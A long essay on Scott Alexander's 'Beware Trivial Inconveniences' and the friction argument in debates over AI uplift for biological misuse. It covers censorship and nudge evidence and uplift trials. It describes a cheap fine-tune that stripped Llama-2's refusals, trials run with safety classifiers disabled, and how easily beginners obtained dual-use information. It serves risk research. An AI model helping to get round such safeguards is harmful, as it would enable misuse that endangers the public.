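# "Beware Trivial Inconveniences" and the Friction Argument in AI Misuse Debates

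## The 2009 post and the evidence on small obstacles

Scott Alexander's *Beware Trivial Inconveniences* (2009) is a short essay on why small obstacles deter far more behaviour than their size suggests. He published it under the pen name Yvain on LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning and, increasingly, to the risks of artificial intelligence. The essay is not about AI, but since November 2023 people have cited it in disputes over whether AI models make serious harm easier, for instance by helping someone build a weapon. Some participants hold that a model adds no danger if it only repeats what is already on the internet. Their opponents reply that finding and understanding this material takes enough effort to stop many people, so a model that removes the effort matters. This reply is the friction argument, where "friction" means any time, effort, money or awkwardness that stands between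 a person and an action.

The wiki entry *Trivial Inconvenience* on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site, uses the term only for frictions that are easy to overcome but still change what many people do. How common these obstacles are and whom they stop are empirical questions, and researchers had studied them well before anyone worried about chatbots.

### What Alexander claimed

Alexander's main example is the Great Firewall, the system the Chinese government uses to block foreign websites. On a short visit to China, he got around it from an internet café with a free proxy, a server that fetches blocked pages for a user. Chinese users had dozens of similar methods, most of which required little technical knowledge. Alexander argued that the government could tolerate this because a small inconvenience was enough to discourage casual exploration. He conceded that the firewall does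 not stop people who already distrust the government and look for foreign sites, but he thought they probably already know what they would find there.

Alexander also gives everyday examples. Overcoming Bias, the blog that LessWrong grew out of, accepted contributions from anyone who emailed them to a moderator, but very few readers did. Once LessWrong let people post directly, several dozen began writing. Companies sell an $800 television with a $200 rebate and count on buyers not to fill in the form. In an auction experiment by Prelec and Simester, people paying by credit bid twice as much for the same prize as people paying cash, which Alexander attributed to the small inconvenience of getting the cash and handing it over.

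Alexander also thought small obstacles could be useful in policy. A state pension scheme that enrols everyone, but lets people leave after some paperwork, would keep most of them saving without compelling anybody. He liked the economist Robin Hanson's idea of a special shop for goods that the state would otherwise ban. As a joke, he proposed putting it at the end of a potholed road and opening it for two hours on weekdays, which would discourage most buyers of certain drugs but still let the "true believers" get them.

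Alexander said he knew of no unifying psychological theory behind these cases, but he guessed at loss aversion, weakness of will, and the brain's habit of using emotional shortcuts instead of weighing costs and benefits. The cases are varied, and readers disputed several of them in the comments. One commenter said that emailing a moderator means waiting and risking rejection, which are rational reasons not to write. Another compared submitting a post to walking onto a stage, and Alexander had himself admitted that embarrassment played a part. Rebates let companies charge different prices to different people, since a buyer who really needs the $200 will fill in the form. Cash may restrain spending because people feel they are giving something away, whether or not it is inconvenient to get. Alexander had also taken the auction result second-hand from Jonah Lehrer's *How We Decide*, which its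 publisher later pulled from shops.

### Casual and committed actors

A simple threshold model supplies the mechanism that the essay lacks. Suppose each person has a limit on how much inconvenience they would tolerate to do a particular thing, and acts if the inconvenience is below that limit. Raising the inconvenience from *c* to *c* + *d* changes the behaviour only of people whose limits lie between those two values. If *F*(*c*) is the share of people who would give up at inconvenience *c*, the obstacle deters a share equal to *F*(*c* + *d*) − *F*(*c*). The effect depends on both the size of the obstacle and the number of people whose limits are just above the existing level of inconvenience.

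The model predicts that a small obstacle will have a disproportionately large effect when many people are nearly undecided about whether to act. It will have no effect if everyone is firmly set on acting or firmly set against it, because nobody is close enough to the threshold to be swayed. The second kind of population is easier to imagine, since few of us could describe the person who will use a feature that takes one click but ignore it when it takes two.

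In an invented example, 1,000 people read a web page, of whom 950 would spend at most one minute getting to it and 50 would spend up to an hour. A five-minute obstacle would cut the readership by 95% and stop none of the 50. A fifty-minute obstacle would have the same effect. The 950 are casual actors, who give up at a small obstacle, and the 50 are committed actors, who will work past it.

Whether the five-minute obstacle succeeds depends on whom it needs to stop. It works almost completely for a censor who wants to keep a newspaper from shaping public opinion, but it prevents nothing if the page is dangerous and only the 50 would ever act on it. Alexander makes the same point in his concession about the firewall, and much of the later disagreement over AI is about this distinction.

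### The Great Firewall as a test case

Few people in China get round the firewall. Earlier estimates ranged from 3% to 30% of internet users, but a leak of documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese surveillance company, gave researchers better data. Batke and Edelson (2026), in *Behind the Great Firewall*, analysed the company's weekly reports on internet traffic in Xinjiang from January to July 2023. Foreign traffic averaged just over 4% of the total, which is the most that could have travelled through virtual private networks (VPNs), the usual tool for evading the censors. From the number of addresses that connected to Google, Batke and Edelson estimate that at least about 100,000 people a day, or 0.4% of the region's population, got round the firewall. They think the figure for China as a whole is likely to be a few per cent.

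The outcome is the one Alexander described, but the low number alone is not enough to establish the cause. Batke and Edelson say their data cannot distinguish people who are afraid from people who lack the know-how, cannot be bothered, or are content with Chinese apps. They also doubt that getting a VPN in China is still as simple as downloading one to a phone, since Beijing has cracked down on the tools, so the inconvenience Alexander called trivial in 2009 may no longer be trivial.

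The political scientist Margaret Roberts has made the fullest case that inconvenience explains why most people stay behind China's Great Firewall. In a talk that Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research centre wrote up as *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, she described this kind of censorship as a tax on information, which takes people's time and money in amounts small enough to explain away. In her view, most people don't use a VPN because it is too much trouble for what they would gain, not because they fear punishment. Those who do use one are overwhelmingly 35 or younger, and they tend to have degrees, speak English, have spent time abroad and follow international politics. They are the committed actors of the threshold model, and Roberts notes that friction makes them easier to identify for a government that wants to watch them.

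Her rule has exceptions. VPN downloads spiked after the chemical explosion at Tianjin in 2015, when people wanted news of the disaster. They had also risen the year before, after the government blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014 during protests in Hong Kong. The Open Technology Fund points out that Instagram's users could have got a VPN at any time before that day, but did so only because of the block. Many then went on from pictures of pop stars to banned political sites. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern during the pandemic. The amount of inconvenience a person will tolerate can therefore change, and casual actors become committed ones when an obstacle blocks something they care about.

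If inconvenience is what stops people from evading censorship, removing it should lead more of them to do so. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) tested this with an experiment. The details here come from the 2018 draft. Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities, set aside 331 who already used a tool to evade censorship, and divided the other 1,476 at random. Two thirds received a free 18-month subscription to a premium tool that normally cost $25 a month. It took less than a minute to set up and then ran by itself.

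Two thirds of the students, chosen in a separate random draw, received encouragement to read foreign news. They got newsletters about blocked sites for two months, then four quizzes over another two months that paid $2.50 for an answer they could find on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. Students without the tool got the same material, to test whether encouragement alone changed their views.

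Free access alone did very little. Only 55% of the students who received the tool without encouragement activated it. The researchers sent other students a free account with Youku, a video service, through the same channels, and 86% of them activated it within a week. Even among students who actively used the anti-censorship tool, fewer than 5% regularly looked at foreign news sites.

The newsletters changed little either, but the quizzes worked. While the payments lasted, encouraged students who had activated the tool spent 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site. After the payments stopped, all the students who had received both access and encouragement still averaged 3.4 extra minutes a week there. At the end, about 23% of that group paid to renew the tool.

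This fits poorly with Alexander's essay, which describes a longing for freedom of information that having to search for "how to set up proxy" could stop. These students had little such longing. Chen and Yang conclude that the main cause was low demand, and that demand was low because students underestimated what foreign news would tell them. Yang told the American Economic Association, "We have to carefully think about the demand for information too." ChinaFile's *Evading the Locknet* has a similar explanation for the country at large. A provider of circumvention tools told researchers that Chinese apps have replaced foreign ones so thoroughly that people almost never run into a blocked site by accident.

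The result counts less against the threshold model. Chen and Yang had excluded everyone who already owned a tool, 22% of the participants at the more elite university, so they were studying the people whom the small obstacle had already held back. Under the model, those people should want foreign news only slightly, and they behaved that way. Removing nearly all of the obstacle was not enough to get them to read it, but quizzes that paid a few dollars were. Chen and Yang also allow that some students may have put off the setup or faced a one-time mental barrier to visiting a foreign news site, and both of those are frictions. The experiment does rule out the idea that every small obstacle holds back many people who would act as soon as it was removed.

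Sometimes many people do use a blocked service once they can reach it. In late May and early June 2023, WhatsApp traffic from Xinjiang jumped, and within a few weeks the number of users had grown by several orders of magnitude. Batke and Edelson suspect that a new tool or a technical change briefly let the traffic through. People in Xinjiang wanted to talk to their friends more than the Beijing students wanted to read the *New York Times*.

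One of the first commenters on Alexander's post attributed the firewall's effectiveness to fear instead. The commenter argued that Chinese users who do not know it is safe to evade the censors may have no good way of finding out, and that the government can encourage them to imagine the worst. Chen and Yang found little sign of such fear. A reward of $2.50 is too small to overcome real dread, and most of the students who used the tool looked at pornography with it, although they knew that the service logged their activity. However, these were elite students in Beijing, at a time when no Chinese law explicitly regulated VPNs. Fear probably explains much more in Xinjiang, where the state has severely punished people merely for having WhatsApp on their phones.

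### Defaults and the size of nudges

Alexander's opt-out pension is a nudge, a policy that changes how people encounter a choice without forbidding any option or changing its price much. Several commenters wanted organ donation to work the same way, with everyone a donor unless they sign a form. One commenter replied with evidence from the sociologist Kieran Healy that opt-out rules change how many people agree to donate, but not necessarily how many organs hospitals obtain, because in many countries the bottleneck is organisation and logistics. Removing a small obstacle may have little effect if a bigger one remains.

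Since 2022, researchers have openly disputed how large nudge effects are in general. That year, a team led by Stephanie Mertens pooled 447 measured effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations, which they called small to medium, according to Data Colada, a blog on research methods. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. When they corrected for the tendency of successful trials to be published more often than failed ones, the average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14.

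Their title is stronger than their results, at least on friction. Mertens's team had sorted nudges into three types: giving people information, assisting them with reminders and the like, and changing the structure of the choice. Defaults and changes in effort belong to the structural type. Maier and colleagues found strong evidence against any average effect of information nudges. For structural nudges, the corrected estimate was 0.12, with a range from zero to 0.43, and the evidence was inconclusive. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the structural estimate rose to 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely if an effect existed as if it did not.

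A single average may also not mean anything. Data Colada objected that the exercise pooled wildly different studies, and in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* Maier and colleagues agreed that this variation was an important issue. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) takes the objection further. The correction models assume that true effects spread symmetrically around their average. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a model centred near zero implies a large number of unpublished negative results. The same numbers would arise if most nudges did almost nothing and a minority did a lot, and nobody can tell from the data alone which reading is right. The second reading fits Alexander's examples fairly well, but it would also mean that nobody can assume a given obstacle is one of the powerful ones without measuring it.

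A complete record of trials avoids much of this problem. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States. The average nudge in the units' trials raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 1.4 percentage points, an 8% increase on the starting level. In a comparison set of studies from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, accounts for about 70% of the gap.

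The units' average effect is modest but real, and it is the best single estimate available of what a small change typically does at scale. It is an imperfect guide to friction because the trials include letters and other messages as well as obstacles. In the working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) compared their results with the forecasts of academics and practitioners. Most forecasters expected bigger effects than the units achieved, while people who worked on nudges for a living were almost exactly right. Alexander wrote for readers who underestimated small obstacles, but by 2020 many forecasters were overestimating the effects of small changes. Sceptics have since gained support in at least one field. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, after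 the same kind of correction for publication bias.

### Obstacles to harmful acts

The people in these studies were reading the news, chatting with friends, or responding to a government office. None of the researchers measured people who wanted to hurt someone, which is the case that matters for misuse. Alexander's closest example was the inconvenient drug shop, which he offered as a joke.

A commenter on the post gave the example of a deadbolt on a front door. It will not stop a burglar who is set on robbing that particular house, but it is enough trouble to deter an opportunist. Another commenter replied that the opportunist will try an easier house down the street, so the lock protects its owner but may do nothing for the neighbourhood.

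That exchange adds a condition to the threshold model, which is that friction prevents an act only if it applies to every easy way of doing it. In the illustration above, the five-minute obstacle removed 950 readers because the page had no substitute. If the same text were on another site one minute away, the casual readers would find it there, and the obstacle would reduce traffic to the page but not the number of people who read the text. Unlike a single lock, the firewall comes close to meeting this condition, because it covers a whole country's connections to the foreign sites it blocks.

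## The 2023 dispute over "already on the internet"

In October 2023, researchers from MIT and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a study that set off a long argument about whether AI models add anything to what an attacker can already find online. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and alter it. Meta, the model's maker, had trained one version to refuse dangerous requests, and outside developers had retrained the other to answer everything. The retraining cost about $200, whereas training such a model from scratch would have cost $3 million to $6 million.

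The study was a hackathon in which seventeen people, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, played terrorists who were open about their aims. They had one to three hours to work out how to obtain a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and they could also search the web. Meta's version refused almost every openly malicious request, while the retrained version nearly always tried to help. No participant put together a complete plan, though one came very close. The models invented facts and citations, which wasted a lot of the participants' time. Where participants had missed something important, the researchers questioned the retrained model themselves and found that it could supply the answer if the user knew what to ask.

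These results show that refusals make a difference and that anyone can cheaply remove them from an open-weight model. But the experiment could not establish whether the retrained model was more useful than the internet, because every participant had both. It therefore did not measure what researchers call uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. The researchers had also compiled their checklist of key information from public sources, so a skilled searcher could have found all of it.

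One of the study's authors later conceded in an online discussion that a group limited to Google would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had considered one but decided against it. The author also accepted that the study does not establish that the open models of 2023 made bioterrorism significantly easier for non-experts, but stood by the study's warning about more capable future models.

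Gopal and colleagues answered the objection that this information was already on the internet in the 1 November version of their paper. They wrote that a model helps people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, explains difficult subjects to non-experts and saves them from combing through many web pages. They said they were not claiming that the information was otherwise unattainable. "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior," they concluded. This is the friction argument, although they cited neither Alexander's post nor any research on behaviour to support it.

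### The substitution and blocker principles

The online discussion was about *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. It mainly criticized a policy paper by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn checked the paper's citations on biological risk and found no good evidence behind them. Some led to statements by AI companies that had not published their data. Others led to an earlier experiment by some of the hackathon researchers, in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. That experiment also had no internet-only group.

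1a3orn proposed two tests that any case for banning open models should pass. One, the substitution principle, requires evidence that a model gives people information they cannot easily get from other sources, such as websites, textbooks or videos. For example, nobody gains by stopping a model from explaining gunpowder, because an encyclopedia explains it too. 1a3orn wrote that a model does not contribute to the danger if someone can replace it with another source "with only a little inconvenience".

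The blocker principle requires evidence that missing information is a significant obstacle to building the weapon. For an atomic bomb, the main obstacle is obtaining refined uranium, so governments restrict uranium rather than physics textbooks. 1a3orn argued that if other obstacles make up 99.9% of the difficulty of building a biological weapon and lack of knowledge makes up 0.1%, a model can remove only that 0.1%.

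The essay largely succeeded as a criticism of the evidence. Several commenters who worried about future models agreed that nobody had yet run the right experiment. Some objected that 1a3orn had blurred the difference between present and future models, since Seger and colleagues had said in a footnote that they were not claiming existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn accepted that the distinction deserved more attention but pointed out that the same paper advised readers to assume the next generation might be capable enough to pose extreme risks.

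The substitution principle is more open to question. Its formal statement depends on the word "easily", and in explaining it 1a3orn treats a little inconvenience as no obstacle, which is the assumption Alexander warns against in his essay.

### The comment that cited the 2009 post

Chris Leong made the connection in a comment on 1a3orn's essay. On 3 November, Leong copied the comment to the Effective Altruism Forum, beneath freedomandutility's *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* (2023), which linked to the essay. Leong admitted to only skimming the argument, but suspected that the substitution principle had the wrong framing. Leong wrote that a model can make the situation worse even if people could easily find the information elsewhere, adding "see beware trivial inconveniences". Leong thought 1a3orn had significantly underrated the risks by neglecting this.

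Leong did not develop the point, and the replies addressed only Leong's other remarks, on temporary regulation and on what counts as evidence. The citation shows that 1a3orn's inference is not valid in general, since a little inconvenience sometimes changes what many people do, but it does not show that would-be bioterrorists are among them.

Others made the friction argument without citing the post. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) made it in June, months before the hackathon. Sandbrink suggested that the lack of a clear path may discourage people with little technical skill, because they would have to piece together a lot of information from the internet. Concrete instructions from a model would make biological misuse look more achievable, so more people might try it and one might succeed.

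Sandbrink's example is al-Qaeda, which began serious work on one biological agent only after American officials had publicly discussed the danger of bioterrorism. The case supports his claim that perceptions matter. However, a public warning changed al-Qaeda's perception without any new technical help, so by the same reasoning warnings about AI and bioterrorism could also encourage attempts. 1a3orn complained that Sandbrink had not explained why a language model would change perceptions in this way when online videos, textbooks and amateur laboratories would not.

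Another version of the argument starts from the popularity of chatbots. Gopal and colleagues observed that people routinely ask them for things they could have looked up. A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* gave the example that anybody can learn to build a web application from free material over many hours, but asking ChatGPT to build it is much easier. If public information were as good as a model trained on it, few people would bother with the model. The hackathon author who had conceded the missing control group similarly described the best models as cheap domain experts that can work as tutors.

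This argument is good evidence that models reduce friction for ordinary tasks. It also shows that not every reader can find, understand and apply a text just because it is public. But millions of people want web applications, and their behaviour is weak evidence of how many people would use a model to plan a massacre.

### Marginal risk

In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the comparison with existing sources more precise in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They defined the marginal risk of open-weight models as the extent to which these models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies, such as web search, already allow. The choice of baseline matters because a model might add a lot of risk compared with a library but very little compared with a closed chatbot whose safeguards are easy to get round.

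Their framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, gives evidence of the marginal risk, considers how hard the new risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The hackathon study identified its threat clearly and covered existing defences in part, but lacked the other four steps. The researchers added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but cannot establish by itself that open models increase the risk.

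Kapoor and colleagues say that a model that provides biological information available on Wikipedia merely duplicates an existing risk. This resembles the substitution principle, but they treat fake sexual images differently. Although people had been making such images with Photoshop for years, Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models add considerable marginal risk, partly because developers can tune them to depict particular people, and partly because non-experts find the tuned models much easier to use than Photoshop. Reduced friction can therefore count as marginal risk.

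The two cases differ mainly in the evidence. By 2024 people had used open models to make vast numbers of these images, and the harm to victims was well documented. The images also fit the threshold model, since many people seem willing to make one if it takes no skill and few would learn photo editing to do it. Nobody had comparable evidence for biological weapons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically measure models against existing tools.

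### Would inconvenience stop an attacker?

One commenter on *Propaganda or Science*, who had a degree in molecular biology, was not very worried about terrorists who lack commitment. The commenter argued that someone serious about a biological weapon could enrol in an undergraduate microbiology course, and that most people who have carried out attacks of similar complexity had a background in science or engineering. The commenter also found it hard to imagine someone who could accurately follow a model's increasingly complex instructions but could not find the same information elsewhere. On this view, all the dangerous people are committed, so a small obstacle would not stop them.

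History gives some reason to doubt this, because determined people do not always find or understand what they need. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, was highly committed, and its lead biological researcher had a doctorate in virology. Yet according to Sandbrink, the cult's weapons developers apparently failed to understand a basic fact, which GPT-4 readily explains, about the toxin they were trying to make.

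A person can also be committed to causing harm but not to a particular method. Someone who wants to kill many people may never look seriously at biology because it seems hopeless, and may turn to a gun or a bomb instead. An hour spent learning that a biological attack is feasible could change that person's choice. This is the most plausible way for friction to matter among dangerous people, though neither side offered data on how many of them choose their methods this way.

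The same commenter thought that the main barriers to a biological weapon are practical, and several others agreed. Someone can know how to make a bomb without having the skill to make one safely. 1a3orn cited an analysis from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute which argued that developing a working weapon is far harder than acquiring the basic knowledge. The hackathon author replied that a tutor helps most with practical work. As a newcomer to a laboratory, the author had mostly asked senior students which method to use to check a result, and a model can often answer that kind of question.

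Another participant weakened the case against open models in particular by pointing out that closed commercial models also answer innocent-sounding laboratory questions. If most of the useful help comes from such questions, restricting open models leaves attackers an easy substitute.

It was also unclear whether written advice could replace tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Sandbrink left that question open, and researchers only later began to test it in controlled trials. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends studying the whole chain of steps from developing a harmful substance to deploying it, a broader version of the blocker principle. It concludes that the evidence available at the time did not support the popular concerns.

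Some participants doubted that many people want to carry out such an attack. One argued that it might have been easy to engineer a virus like the one that causes Covid, yet apparently nobody had, and predicted that people still would not do so once they had better models. But attacks could be rare either because few people want to carry them out or because they are difficult. The low number of people who evade China's firewall could also have either explanation, though Chen and Yang's experiment pointed to a lack of interest. If interest in attacks is similarly low, making information easier to get will produce few new attackers.

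A further objection is that the friction argument would also justify restricting ordinary technologies. 1a3orn imagined a world in which nobody invented Google search until 2020, and rewrote the hackathon paper's defence of its conclusions with "Google search" in place of "LLMs". Every sentence still made sense, but few people would want to outlaw search engines because of it. A commenter who favoured open-source AI added that bioweapons makers also benefit from paper, computers and electric light. This commenter expected AI to help with making weapons, as it does with most things, and wanted evidence that it helps more with weapons than with other work.

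The analogy shows that reduced friction cannot justify a ban by itself, though the reduction may still do harm. Search engines may have made some attacks slightly easier and still been well worth having. The decision depends on the size of the added risk and the benefits that come with it. 1a3orn thought that speeding up all laboratory work by 40%, including that of terrorists, would probably be good for the world. Another commenter suggested asking whether a model helps attackers more than defenders, which seems a better test than comparing weapons with everything else.

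That weighing is difficult when a single successful attack could be catastrophic. A censor can tolerate a few per cent of people getting through, but a defence against pandemics that stops 95% of attackers may still fail completely if the other 5% include somebody competent. Evidence that small obstacles change average behaviour therefore offers little reassurance about exceptional people. But when one successful attack could kill millions, even a small increase in the number of capable attackers matters a great deal.

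### Starters and finishers

An invented example shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose that ten people a year start trying to build a biological weapon, and each has a 0.1% chance of finishing. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. Now suppose that easier information persuades another 40 people to start. The result depends on how capable they are:

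| Who starts | Expected successes a year | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| The original 10 | 0.01 | – |
| 40 more, equally likely to finish | 0.05 | Five times as many |
| 40 more, each 100 times less likely to finish | 0.0104 | 4% more |

More generally, if *n* people with a chance *p* of finishing are joined by *m* newcomers with a chance *q*, the expected number of successes rises by a factor of 1 + (*m*/*n*)(*q*/*p*). With four newcomers for every original starter, the risk doubles if the newcomers are a quarter as likely to finish. The result is nearly the same if one success is enough, because at chances this small the probability of at least one success almost equals the expected number. That probability is about 1% with the original ten people and 4.9% with 50 equally capable ones.

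The blocker principle and the friction argument are about different parts of this calculation. 1a3orn adds up the difficulties facing a person who has already decided to build a weapon and asks how much of the total a model removes, which bears on *p*, the chance of finishing. The friction argument is about how many people start. Suppose the whole project takes 1,000 hours, and the first hour is spent searching for information. A model that saves that hour removes only 0.1% of the work, but for somebody who would have given up during the search, it removes the obstacle that would have stopped them.

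That person would then face another 999 hours of work. Somebody who gives up after an hour of reading because it is tedious is very unlikely to complete them, so the newcomers would resemble those in the table's last row. Sandbrink's account also suggests this, because he expects the extra attempts to come especially from people without laboratory experience, who may underestimate how hard the work is. But *q* could be much closer to *p* if the search had discouraged capable people by hiding that the project was feasible, or if the model kept helping the newcomers through the later stages.

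The same uncertainty affects estimates of the real risk. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that openly releasing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only well-safeguarded closed models had such abilities. Most of those expected deaths come from an increase of somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points in the annual chance of a pandemic as lethal as Covid. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain, because it depends heavily on how many would-be bioterrorists are at least slightly competent.

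## Trials comparing AI with the internet, 2024 to 2026

Researchers cannot count would-be bioterrorists, but they can make the comparison that the hackathon lacked. They set everyone the same task with internet access, and give half of the participants an AI model as well. If a model only repeats what people can easily find elsewhere, as the substitution principle supposes, the two groups should do equally well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defended this design in *Why Do We Take LLMs Seriously as a Potential Source of Biorisk?* (2025), arguing that the internet is the most accessible alternative to a model.

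The design also gives "easily" a practical meaning. Someone who needs six hours to find an answer online and ten minutes to get it from a model will do better with the model in a one-day trial, but perhaps not in a two-month one. The result therefore depends on the time allowed as well as on the model. The baseline is also becoming artificial, because search engines now show AI answers. Researchers have to block those answers for the internet-only groups, who then use a version of the internet that most people no longer see.

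### Early trials of planning

Two organisations published comparisons of this kind in early 2024. At RAND, an American research institute, Mouton and colleagues had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well. Experts judged whether the plans would work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difference between the two groups was not significant (*p* = 0.64), meaning that chance alone would often produce a gap of that size. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and they refused some of the teams' requests. With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

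OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

These trials compared written plans, and the models soon improved. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work.

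### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 beginners in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The research group Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All of them took a four-hour course on using AI before the researchers divided them at random. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

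The participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out a method, pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment without a teacher. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

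The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people did so with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%).

| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Measuring out liquids | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing cells (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
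| Measuring genetic material | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although the one for growing cells is close (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference for growing cells is significant (80% against 62%). The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

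So few people finished the core tasks that the trial was much less sensitive than its designers had intended, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The designers had expected 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish, while forecasters and subject experts predicted 12% and 27%. Like the forecasters who overestimated nudges, they overestimated the effect of the intervention, and they also underestimated how hard the tasks were.

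Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32. AI most likely gives a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with it making no difference or slightly reducing the chance of success. A threefold or fourfold gain is unlikely for these models and users.

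People with AI also got further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a greater share of the AI group than of the control group got that far. More of the AI group also started each task. In the DNA task, the AI group asked for materials sooner than the control group but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate, so some of the speed was wasted.

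*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, smaller trial that pointed in the same direction. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory attempted a simpler three-day task. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 completed it, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. An early lead that later narrows is what one would expect if the model mainly saved time, but with five people in each group, the differences could easily be chance. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck.

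### A fourfold gain at the computer

The same month that Active Site published its results, researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, reported a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Some were exam questions and others programming tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with technical backgrounds usually did one task under one condition.

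Zhang and colleagues report that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy itself rose roughly 3.5 times, from about 5% to over 17%. The AI users also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On many problems, the models did better alone than with a beginner using them.

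The researchers also report that 89.6% of the people with AI had little difficulty getting dual-use information, which could serve good or harmful ends. This figure counts people who gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards, so it may include some who met a refusal and didn't mention it. An exam question also probably seems more innocent than a request from someone planning an attack. Even so, the result is evidence against relying on refusals to keep such information from beginners.

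On one set of problems, AI users scored slightly lower than the control group, 0.53 against 0.58. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper for that set, so nobody had to search for it, and they suspect that this removed most of what AI could contribute. If so, much of the gain on other problem sets came from saving people a search, which is the kind of help central to the friction argument. This evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. Their analysis of the participants' writing also suggests a different explanation, since AI increased the correction of major errors but had no clear effect on how much independent research people did.

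### Why both results can hold

The two trials used models of about the same age, so progress in AI does not explain the difference. Laboratory work needs manual skill that exam questions do not, but this alone would not erase a fourfold gain. If four times as many people reached the bench with a correct plan, and each had the same chance of success there, four times as many would finish. For the gain to shrink, AI must have improved people's plans less in the laboratory trial, or people who had a correct plan with AI must have succeeded less often at the bench than those who had one without it.

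Time is one likely reason. The participants in Cambridge had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so people using only the internet could make up for slow searches. Their problems were also open-ended. An exam question contains the technical terms a model needs to answer well, but a beginner in a lab may not know what to ask or may not notice when the answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

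The measures also differ, since Zhang and colleagues scored answers to separate problems, while Active Site's main result required three successes from the same person. Active Site's data on the 22 steps suggest that a model could improve people's performance on many steps even if most of them still didn't finish.

### Tacit knowledge or bad advice?

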